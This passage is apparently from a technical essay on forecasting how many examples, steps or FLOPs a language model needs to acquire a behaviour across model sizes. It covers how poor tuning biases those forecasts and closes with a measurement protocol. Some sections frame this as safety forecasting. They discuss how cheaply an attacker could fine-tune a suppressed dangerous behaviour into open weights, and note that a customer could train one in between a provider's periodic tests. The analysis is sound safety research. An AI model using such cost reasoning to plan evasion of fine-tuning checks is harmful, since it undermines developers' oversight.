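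These figures are consistent with the finding in *Bits That Count* that a few bits can elicit an ability. But they count trained parameters, not examples or steps, and finding good values for only 100 parameters might take a long time. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), which also trains a random selection of a model's weights, reports that the method works on different models as long as the learning rate is right. Larger datasets required more trained parameters. Choosing whole columns of a matrix worked less well than choosing weights at random, so the result here also depends on which parameters are trained, not only on how many.

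If small adapters are enough to elicit an ability, extra adapter capacity can't be the main reason large models learn it more easily. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 examples of worked reasoning recovered substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but produced small or negative gains in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Rank-1 LoRA also produced substantial gains in the largest model, although it trained only about 10 million parameters, or 0.03% as many as full fine-tuning. If the smaller models were fully fine-tuned, as the comparison implies, they had at least 150 times as many trainable parameters as this adapter and still improved little or got worse.

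The smaller models' validation loss improved, but their reasoning hardly did. Thinking Machines' supervised comparisons of rank also measured loss, so a behaviour may still take a different number of examples to appear at different ranks. A researcher can check this by retraining the smallest model at four times the rank, with a newly tuned learning rate. The smallest model's adapter has the least capacity at a given rank, so if the model still needs the same number of examples, capacity is unlikely to be distorting the trend.

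## Why does too little tuning make large models look costlier?

Someone who has chosen a sensible unit, learning-rate schedule and LoRA rank still has to search for the best settings, and usually searches least thoroughly at the largest model sizes. The argument that this distorts the trend has three premises:

1. The best of k trials is never cheaper than the true optimum, so a limited search overstates the cost.
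2. Large models get fewer trials than small ones, and often inherit their settings from them.
3. The settings that suit a large model lie somewhere else, or in a narrower range.

If all three premises hold, the overstatement grows with model size, and large models look harder to train than they are. The premise about the best of k trials is true by definition, apart from noise. The other two are claims about what researchers do and how models behave, and they have exceptions.

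### How quickly a search improves

Suppose that a share q of the settings in a search range are good, meaning that they give a cost close to the minimum. If a researcher tries k settings at random, the chance that at least one is good is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A tuning curve, which plots the best result so far against the number of trials, shows the same thing for results of any quality. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate the curve from trials already run. Suppose that five random settings needed 1,000, 1,500, 2,500, 4,000 and 8,000 examples. If these five represent the whole range fairly, a single trial needs 3,400 examples on average. The chance that the best of n trials needs more than 1,000 is (4/5)^n, the chance that it needs more than 1,500 is (3/5)^n, and so on. The expected best of two trials is therefore 2,080 examples, and the expected best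 of four is about 1,380. A curve still falling this fast at the last trial suggests that the model is under-tuned.

Which of two models looks better can depend on how many tuning trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each for two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy in searches of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy in longer ones. The ranking of a small language model and a large one could also reverse as the number of trials increases.

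Estimated tuning curves are also unreliable when they are based on few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the same pool of results for a pair of text classifiers. Only one sample's estimates showed one classifier overtaking the other. They address this problem with a confidence band. They calculate upper and lower limits on the share of settings that reach each score, then use the relation between one trial and k trials to convert these into limits on the whole tuning curve.

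With very few trials, such limits are too wide to be useful. If four of 12 random settings are good, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from 10% to 65%. If one of four is good, the interval runs from about 1% to 81%. A researcher who has tried four settings on the largest model therefore can't tell from the results whether the search was adequate.

How much a short search loses depends on how many hyperparameters matter. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three cases: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. Near the best settings, the average score followed a quadratic, with normally distributed noise. This pattern held for 44%, 57% and 34% of the settings, respectively, even though the search ranges were broad.

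In a bowl with γ dimensions, the share of settings that come within a distance δ of the best score is proportional to δ^(γ/2). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which is lower than the number a researcher varies because some barely affect the score. If the bowl filled the whole search range, the typical best trial would fall short of the optimum by these shares of the gap between the best and worst settings:

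| Effective number of hyperparameters | Best of 4 trials | Best of 12 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 40% | 24% |

If the learning rate is the only setting that matters, four trials may be enough, as long as the range includes the best rate. LoRA fine-tuning may be close to this case. *Learning Rate Matters* reports that, for the PiSSA variant on the Gemma model, tuning the batch size at a fixed, low learning rate gave at most 16.1% accuracy, while tuning the learning rate gave about 20.6% with any of the three batch sizes. These are differences in accuracy, and the excess in cost could be larger.

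### Do large models get fewer trials?

Large models usually get less tuning because each trial takes more compute. In the earlier worked example, models with 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters need 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 examples, and the FLOPs for one run quadruple with each step up in size. A compute budget that covers 48 runs on the smallest model covers 12 on the middle one and three on the largest. Lourie and colleagues (2023) recommend comparing models of different sizes at equal total cost, calculated as the number of trials multiplied by the cost of each. That is fair for choosing which model to use, but wrong for estimating acquisition cost, which requires finding the minimum at every size.

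Pretraining studies follow the same pattern, even when tuning is their main subject. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 processor-hours. They still found that a full grid search would take too much compute, and used results from small models to guide the search at larger sizes. *Learning Rate Matters* likewise tests fewer LoRA variants on its larger models.

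Inherited settings can be far from the best. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rates for models with 520 million parameters were generally between 4 × 10⁻³ and 8 × 10⁻³. They compare these with the rates of 1 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻³ that Semenov and colleagues used for somewhat larger models, after carrying them over from smaller ones. The two groups also used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

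But a large model can do well with few trials if the researcher extrapolates the trend in the best settings for smaller models instead of copying those settings. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the best settings for models of up to about half a billion parameters, then used them to predict settings for a model with 1.2 billion. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full sweep at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. So the number of trials is a poor measure of how well tuned a model is unless we also know how the first settings were chosen.

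### Are the good settings harder to find?

Large and small models can have different best learning rates because they differ in width, although the earlier fine-tuning results disagree about the size of the difference. Thinking Machines' formula gives a large difference for Llama models and almost none for Qwen models, while O'Neill and colleagues found none in either family.

*Learning Rate Matters* reports a more extreme example. With a batch size of 128 and rank 128, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did best at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³. At the same batch size, rank and learning rate, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained with ordinary LoRA scored almost zero on mathematics, programming or both. A researcher who copied the small model's best rate could have concluded that the larger model could not learn the task. The two models come from different families and generations,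 so the difference may not be due to size.

It is less clear that the range of good learning rates narrows as models grow. Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size in pretraining. For LoRA, *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a fairly narrow range on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Average accuracy peaked at 77.6% near a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and fell to 66.2% at a quarter of that rate and 61.1% at 2.5 times it. But this result covers only one model, so it can't show that the range narrows with size.

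Other LoRA results suggest that a wide range of learning rates works. Using one learning rate for all of O'Neill and colleagues' models worked almost as well as tuning it separately for each. Nearly every run in their sweep improved on the original model, so a researcher who counted any improvement as success would have been very unlikely to fail.

The width of the good range of learning rates depends on the criterion as well as the model, and a lenient criterion makes a measurement less sensitive to poor tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) trained models on 100,000 mathematics examples at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. At the lowest rate, ordinary LoRA scored 52.8% on a test of school mathematics, while a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1%. Both would meet a criterion of 50%, but only LoRA-GA would meet one of 60%. The study attributes the difference to ordinary LoRA's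 small initial gradients, and reports that proper settings remove the difference.

### Twelve trials against four

Suppose that a third of the search range is good for a small model and a sixth is good for a large one. These shares are realistic for a fairly strict criterion. With the Gemma model, three of the 12 learning rates came within about 10% of the best accuracy in batches of 64, and two did in batches of 16. The chance that a random search finds at least one good setting is then:

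| | 12 trials | 4 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the range is good | 99% | 80% |
| A sixth of the range is good | 89% | 52% |

With 12 trials, the small model almost always gets a good setting, while the large model, with four, misses about half the time. Neither of the large model's disadvantages is very serious alone. It would succeed 89% of the time with as many trials as the small model, and 80% of the time with as wide a range of good settings. With its own narrower range, it would need 26 trials to reach 99%.

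An evenly spaced grid does better than random search if only the learning rate matters. Suppose the search covers a thousandfold range of rates and the good rates span a sixth of it on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 3.2. Twelve evenly spaced rates are a factor of 1.8 apart, so at least one always falls in the good range. Four rates are a factor of 5.6 apart, so one falls in it only about two thirds of the time. But if the researcher searches only near the small model's best rate and the large model's good range lies outside that region, neither method will find it, however many trials are run.

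Now suppose that the search misses and the largest model's measured cost comes out at twice its true value. A twofold error is not extravagant. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied pretraining recipe made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Applied to different parts of the worked example, the same twofold error has different effects:

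| | 1B | 8B | 64B | Fitted exponent | Forecast for 512B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost in examples | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1/3 | 500 |
| Every cost doubled | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | −1/3 | 1,000 |
| Largest model's cost doubled | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | −1/6 | about 1,260 |
| Smallest model's cost doubled | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1/2 | about 315 |

If the researcher tunes every model equally badly, the slope is correct but the forecast is twice what it should be. If only the largest model is badly tuned, the forecast is about 2.5 times what it should be, even though the other two measurements are correct. The slope is then wrong as well as the level, and the forecast gets worse the further the researcher extrapolates. For a model with 4 trillion parameters, it would be about 3.6 times what it should be.

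Changing the unit doesn't help, because the exponent for FLOPs shifts by the same 1/6, from 2/3 to 5/6. Adding more small models would help only a little, because the largest model is at the end of the line, where an error affects the slope most.

### Did the speedup shrink, or the tuning?

The closest evidence comes from a dispute about pretraining optimisers. AdamW, the standard optimiser, adjusts each weight's update separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP process the gradient of a whole weight matrix together. Researchers compare them by speedup, which is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimiser needs. A speedup is therefore a ratio of two training costs, where the criterion is reaching that loss.

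Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best speedup over AdamW was about 1.4 times for the smallest models and only about 1.1 times for the largest. They fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. On this evidence, the other optimisers' advantage disappears as models grow.

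In December 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the decline probably came from the tuning. They tuned each optimiser extensively on a model with 190 million parameters, then used theory to adjust the settings for larger ones. They scaled learning rates by μP, with separate rules for each optimiser, and weight decay in proportion to 1/width. Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser, Shampoo, then kept a speedup of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters.

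When Qiu and colleagues copied the small model's learning rate and weight decay to larger models unchanged, Muon's speedup over AdamW fell rapidly with model size. In another test, they scaled both of Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, and the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Using a rule that suits AdamW but not Muon was enough to produce a decline much like the one Wen and colleagues had reported.

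Qiu and colleagues also explain that modest tuning errors matter so much because pretraining loss can fall as slowly as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, making up a 2% difference in loss takes about 40% more compute (0.02/0.05 = 0.4).

This doesn't prove that poor tuning caused the original decline. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the best learning rates from 12 combinations of model size and data rather than simply copying settings. They held Muon's weight decay constant because one value had stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in every combination they used to test it. A gap of 0.0064 is about 0.2% of the loss, or 4% of compute by the rule above, which is too little to reduce the speedup from 1.4 to 1.1. The error could have been larger at 1.2 billion parameters, which those tests did not include. The two studies also used different batch sizes, and Wen and colleagues reported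 the speedup of 1.1 for models trained on eight times as much data per parameter.

The checks at the largest sizes favour Qiu and colleagues. They doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay for all four optimisers on the larger models, and none of the changes helped. Wen and colleagues ran their full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so it would not have shown whether Muon's predicted settings were worse than AdamW's. A study of acquisition cost can have the same gap if the researcher tunes the large model thoroughly for an ordinary behaviour and then reuses those settings for a suppressed one.

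### When the small models are badly tuned

Poor tuning can also hurt mainly the small models, which reverses the bias. This happened in one of the best-known scaling laws, in which Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.88. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated an exponent of 0.5, meaning that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

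Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. Extrapolated to the same compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula recommends about 3.8 trillion parameters, about 54 times as many.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to its causes. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets, starting with settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and correcting them one at a time:

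| Settings | Exponent on the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Close to the original study | 0.86 and 0.84 |
| Also counting the FLOPs in the model's last layer | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and one AdamW setting for each size, without decay | 0.52 and 0.50 |

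Correcting the compute count explains a little under half of the change on one dataset and about two fifths on the other. The original count left out the last layer, which accounts for roughly 10% of the arithmetic in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Most of the remaining change came from training settings that suited large models better than small ones. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, so a small model could use up its compute budget before reaching the full learning rate. Each batch contained about half a million tokens, so the smallest models took only a few hundred steps.

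At low compute, shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 nats. At high compute, they made little difference. Porian and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to these settings decreases with scale. This seems to contradict Wortsman and colleagues' earlier result, but that experiment tested very high learning rates, at which large models diverge more easily. Porian and colleagues instead started from a recipe designed for long runs of large models and measured which models performed worse because of it.

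Which models look too costly therefore depends on the model size the recipe was tuned for. If a researcher tunes a 1-billion-parameter model and uses the same settings for larger ones, she is likely to overstate the cost of the largest models. If she takes a published recipe for a 70-billion-parameter model and applies it at every size, she may overstate the cost of the smallest ones instead. The cost will then seem to fall too steeply with size, as in the last row of the table with the twofold errors, and the forecast for a larger model will be too low.

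Porian and colleagues' tuning sweep took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, somewhat more than one complete scaling experiment at constant learning rates. In hindsight, they could have found similar settings with about a fourteenth of that compute by using models of at most 57 million parameters. With the tuned settings, a smooth curve fitted the lowest loss at each compute level and predicted larger runs well, while the other settings mostly gave trends that extrapolated poorly. An irregular trend may therefore be a sign of uneven tuning, but a smooth one doesn't prove that the tuning was good.

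### Lucky runs and unfinished runs

A longer search can also make a cost look too low, because picking the lowest result selects for lucky seeds. If 12 settings are equally good and noise scatters the measured costs by about 25%, the lowest of the 12 results is typically about a third below the true cost. With four settings, it is about 23% below.

This error understates the cost at each size, but it can still make large models look relatively costlier. If the smallest model gets 12 trials and the largest gets four, luck lowers the smallest model's cost more. In the worked example, the smallest model's measured cost falls from 4 times the largest model's to about 3.4 times. This effect on the slope adds to that of under-tuning but is smaller. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds and estimating its cost from only those runs removes the advantage of the lucky run.

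The noise may depend on the settings. Lourie and colleagues (2025) retrained the image classifier 128 times at each of eight settings. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.12 percentage points at each of the better settings, but larger at the worst. A researcher who tries few settings and ends up with a poor one may therefore also get a noisier estimate of the cost.

Dropping runs that never meet the criterion can also distort the measured cost, by making it too low. Suppose that five runs of the 1-billion-parameter model, with the same settings and different seeds, would need 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 9,000 examples. The researcher stops every run at 5,000, so two don't finish. If she drops those two, the median cost is 3,000. If she keeps them as "more than 5,000", it is 4,000, which is correct. Statisticians call results like "more than 5,000" censored. Lourie and colleagues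 treat poor trials similarly when they fit their curve, by counting them without using their exact scores.

Dropping unfinished runs always removes the highest-cost ones, but the effect on a forecast depends on which model's runs are dropped. If this lowers the smallest model's cost from 4,000 to 3,000, the fitted line becomes flatter and the forecast for 512 billion parameters rises from 500 to about 610. If it lowers the largest model's cost by the same proportion, from 1,000 to 750, the forecast drops to about 340.

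Unlike a failed seed, a failed setting can be ignored in estimating the cost if another setting works. For example, a learning rate that diverges doesn't affect the minimum if another one succeeds. If every setting fails, the search gives neither a cost nor a lower bound on the true minimum, because an untried setting might have worked. Leaving that model out of the fit without saying so would hide the failure. In a comparable case, Semenov and colleagues reported that they left the optimiser Sophia out of one comparison because it diverged in long runs with small batches, even at lower learning rates.

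### False reassurance

In a safety forecast, overestimating the cost is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a developer is willing to publish the weights of a 512-billion-parameter model if adding a dangerous behaviour would take at least 1,000 expert-written examples. The forecast of 1,260 examples meets this threshold although the true figure is 500, so the developer may publish weights that can't be taken back. If the forecast is too low, the developer may withhold a model unnecessarily, but can reconsider after better measurements.

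An under-tuned measurement is a reasonable estimate of what an attack would cost somebody with little skill and only one attempt, since attackers have to search for good settings too. But with the shares assumed above, even four random trials on the large model find a good setting about half the time. An attacker can also copy a recipe that somebody else has published.

More importantly, an attacker can use the same examples in every trial, so a longer search takes more compute but doesn't require writing more examples. In the worked example, 26 trials on the 64-billion-parameter model, each with 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. That is less than a millionth of the compute needed to pretrain the model on 15 trillion tokens.

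## Which unit suits which forecast, and how should it be measured?

An attacker can reuse the same examples in every trial, so if experts have to write them, a longer search adds very little to the total cost. If the examples are free to download, the search accounts for most of the cost. A forecast of what someone could do to a model should therefore be measured in units of the resource they would run out of first.

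### What does the trainer run out of?

Examples are the natural unit when data are scarce. For instance, few people could write correct examples of help with building a weapon, and most of them would refuse. Counting examples also suits companies that pay for labels. Je and Raffel point out that a company that doesn't know how many examples a task needs can go through costly rounds of labelling and retraining. They say their method of predicting this number typically saves hundreds of labels per task. Examples are a less suitable unit if another model can write them, because data are then no longer scarce. A human-written example may take a minute or a day, so hours of expert work would sometimes be a better measure than any of the four units.

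Steps suit forecasts about elapsed time better than hours do, because hours change with the hardware. Suppose a company lets customers fine-tune its model and tests the result every 200 steps. A customer could train in a harmful behaviour between two tests if doing so takes fewer than 200 steps. But the customer could fit more examples into those steps by using larger batches, so a step count means little unless the batch size is fixed too.

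FLOPs matter when hardware or money limits the trainer, as in long reinforcement-learning runs, but much less in short fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning the 64-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example takes 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about eight minutes on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. Memory is the harder limit. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 128 gigabytes, and many data-centre processors have only 80. Researchers should therefore report the memory needed as well as the FLOP count, because a lack of memory can prevent training even when the FLOP count is low.

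The fraction of pretraining compute is useful for comparing an attacker's effort with the developer's, for example to see whether filtering dangerous text out of pretraining forces an attacker to repeat a sizeable part of that pretraining. It is also the right unit for a legal threshold such as the EU's one third. But someone who fine-tunes an open model doesn't pay for its pretraining, so the fraction doesn't show what they can afford. A hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶-FLOP pretraining run would take the processor above a month, while a tenth of a 10¹⁹-FLOP run would take it about 40 minutes.

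It is better to choose the unit in advance, based on the question, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can also choose the trend. Somebody deciding whether to release a model needs a unit to compare the forecast with a threshold. There is also good reason to publish the model size, token counts, batch size and pretraining total. Readers can then calculate all four units, and are less likely to treat the slope in a single headline unit as a fact about the models.

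### Pretraining compute as the horizontal axis

Pretraining compute can also help with choosing a criterion. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate what score a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can attain after post-training, meaning all the training that follows pretraining. They used results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute. About 98% of post-trained models at any given pretraining compute should score below the curve, which they treat as the boundary of what current methods can attain.

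At 10²⁴ FLOPs, slightly more than it takes to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on difficult science questions. A model of that kind would therefore probably not reach a criterion of 80% on the mathematics problems, however many examples it was trained on, unless somebody found a better recipe.

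Training recipes improve over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, but on mathematics the boundary kept rising. In a separate fit based on parameter count, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose between the earliest and latest dates from 3% to 94% on mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Some of this may be due to longer or better pretraining, since the fit holds only the number of parameters fixed. Even so, a measured cost of acquiring a reasoning ability may go out of date faster than most other measured costs.

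The boundary doesn't show how much training it takes to acquire a behaviour, because the study doesn't count post-training compute. One model at the boundary could have had a thousand examples of further training and another a billion tokens. The benchmarks also measure abilities that developers want their models to have, so they may be a poor guide to behaviours that developers suppress.

### A protocol

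A researcher with a family of open models could measure the cost of a behaviour in this order:

1. Fix the criterion and the test set before training anything. Score the behaviour itself, not only the loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that a lower loss went with better results on their customers' own tests when the model and recipe were the same. But before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks and still did worse on the tests.

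2. Log unique examples, examples seen, total tokens, tokens that carry loss, batch size, steps and FLOPs for every run, including failures. To separate the effect of unique examples from that of steps, vary one and hold the other fixed. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), a study of how to select training data, used sets of 1,024 to 8,192 examples but kept every run at 1,024 steps, by making 16 passes through the smallest set and two through the largest. It also tuned the learning rate for each set size.

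3. Re-tune the learning rate at each model size until the best value lies inside the range tried, with worse results on both sides. If the best value is at the edge, extend the range.

4. Give every size the same number of trials, or report a tuning curve for each. Lourie and colleagues (2023) prefer the median curve to the mean, partly because it doesn't require scores to have finite limits. This helps with acquisition costs, because a single run that never meets the criterion makes the average cost infinite but may leave the median unchanged. Equal trials are affordable when runs are short. In the worked example, 25 runs of the largest model would take a little over three processor-hours, not counting tests.

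5. Double the LoRA rank, re-tune the learning rate and check that the cost stays the same. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, rank 8 ended 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, while rank 128 was within 0.001 nats of it. Rank 64 therefore seems to have been enough for their 5,000 examples, although they didn't re-tune the learning rate for each rank.

6. Keep the batch well below its critical size for every model. One check is to halve the batch and re-tune the learning rate. If the number of examples needed barely changes, the batch was small enough.

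7. Repeat the chosen setting with new seeds, and calculate the cost from the repeats alone.

8. Report the cost of the search separately, as the number of trials and their total FLOPs.

9. Hold out the largest model. Fit the trend to the smaller ones, write down the forecast, and only then train the largest, tuning it as carefully as the others. If it is under-tuned, it may seem to refute a good forecast.

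### Should the learning rate be fixed instead?

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, advise researchers to fix the learning rate or change it with model size by a set formula, rather than re-tune it at each size. They pretrained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and the best rate fell from 4 × 10⁻³ to 1 × 10⁻³ as size increased. They then fitted scaling laws to runs at each of three fixed rates, and to the best runs from a sweep at every combination of model size and data. The fitted laws varied dramatically, and the swept runs gave a less stable fit than a fixed rate.

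They suspect that the sweep added noise because the true best rate fell between the rates they tried, by a different amount for each model. The same noise could easily affect acquisition costs. When the rate is too low, the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/rate, so trying rates a factor of two apart can inflate the cost by up to about 40%. Spacing the rates 25% apart would limit this error to about 12%.

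But a stable fit can have the wrong slope. If every model trains at the smallest model's best learning rate, the error may grow smoothly with size, and the points will still lie close to a line. Even small tuning errors can change a fitted exponent. O'Neill and colleagues fitted curves of loss against model size to six fully fine-tuned Qwen models, all trained at one default learning rate. When they used each model's best rate instead, the exponent on one dataset fell from 0.51 to 0.33, although the default rate had raised loss by only about 0.005 nats on average across their datasets.

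A single learning rate can also be far from the best one for some models. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports best fine-tuning learning rates of around 10⁻³ for its smaller models and 10⁻⁵ for another model, SMDM. These diffusion language models come from different families, so the difference in rates may not be due to size.

A compromise is to sweep the learning rate at every model size, fit a smooth curve to the best rates, and train each model at the rate on the curve. This is close to the formula that Li and colleagues accept. The researcher should still check that slightly higher and lower rates do no better at each size, especially the largest.

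### What conversion can't repair

Converting between units requires information that researchers often leave out. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 don't explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs, and only 17 provide their scores or checkpoints. Most of the 51 don't report any meaningful check of the fitted law.

Without token counts, a reader can't convert examples to FLOPs. O'Neill and colleagues' four datasets differ 18- to 23-fold in answer tokens per example, so "5,000 examples" barely indicates how much text a model learned from. The definition of model size matters too. Li and colleagues refitted data from Porian and colleagues, both including and excluding embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers) from the parameter count. The two fits differed substantially, and more so at larger scales.

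An unknown pretraining total matters less if every model in the family saw the same amount of text, because the fraction then has the same slope as the token count and only its level is unknown. If the totals differ between sizes and the developer doesn't publish them, the slope is unknown too.

Mixing model families causes an error in every unit, because models from different families differ in more than size. Suppose a researcher measures six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the three largest come from a family that needs 50% more examples at any size. A true exponent of −0.33 would appear as about −0.20, and converting to another unit would not reveal the mistake. If the families overlap in size, the researcher can fit parallel lines, one for each family. This assumes that the exponent is the same in both families.

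### How few sizes are too few?

Most open model families come in only a few sizes. O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 over newer Qwen releases because it has six ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, a wider range than the newer releases cover. Their Llama models come in only three sizes. They cite research finding that it takes around five sizes to fit a scaling law safely, and further work showing that a few points are too few to detect a bend in the curve.

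The table shows how uncertain a forecast is if the measured costs scatter by 25% around a straight line. The ranges are 95% intervals. The middle columns assume the researcher must estimate the scatter from the fit itself, and the last two assume repeated runs have already shown it to be 25%.

| Sizes measured | Error in slope | Error in forecast for 512B | Error in slope, scatter known | Error in forecast, scatter known |
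|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: 1B, 3B, 8B | ±2.2 | 80,000-fold | ±0.33 | 5.7-fold |
| Qwen3: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | ±0.21 | 2.8-fold | ±0.15 | 2.1-fold |
| Five sizes spread evenly from 1B to 100B | ±0.22 | 2.5-fold | ±0.13 | 1.8-fold |

Three sizes are almost useless on their own, because a line has two adjustable numbers, which leaves only one point to show how much the measurements scatter. Repeated runs help a lot because they measure the noise directly. Averaging four seeds at each size would also halve the noise, reducing the error in the Qwen3 slope to about ±0.08. But repeated runs don't reveal errors from poor tuning or a curved trend, so these intervals are the best case. Adding the three Llama models to the Qwen3 fit as a parallel line would reduce the slope's error from ±0.21 to about ±0.17.

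These calculations fit a straight line to the logarithms of the costs. Li and colleagues generally advise against fitting power laws this way, because taking logarithms exaggerates errors in small values. That is a problem when errors are about the same absolute size everywhere. The calculations here assume that costs scatter by a similar percentage at every model size, so logarithms give each measurement the right weight.

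A small family also makes the held-out test weak. If a researcher fits a line to the five smaller Qwen3 models and uses it to forecast the cost for the 32-billion-parameter one, the measured cost could be three times the forecast and still be consistent with the line. The test also extends the line to only 2.3 times the size of the largest fitted model, while a forecast for 512 billion parameters extends it by a further factor of 16. Passing the test is therefore only mild support for the trend, although failing it would be good evidence against it.

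No published study appears to measure how much training a model needs to acquire one behaviour across the sizes of an open model family, while re-tuning the learning rate at each size. Doll and colleagues measured the tokens needed to reach a criterion, but used one learning rate throughout. O'Neill and colleagues tried the same range of rates on nine models, but measured the loss after a fixed 5,000 examples. They also trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from two of their datasets. More examples always lowered the loss, and the size of the drop depended mostly on the dataset and much less on model size.
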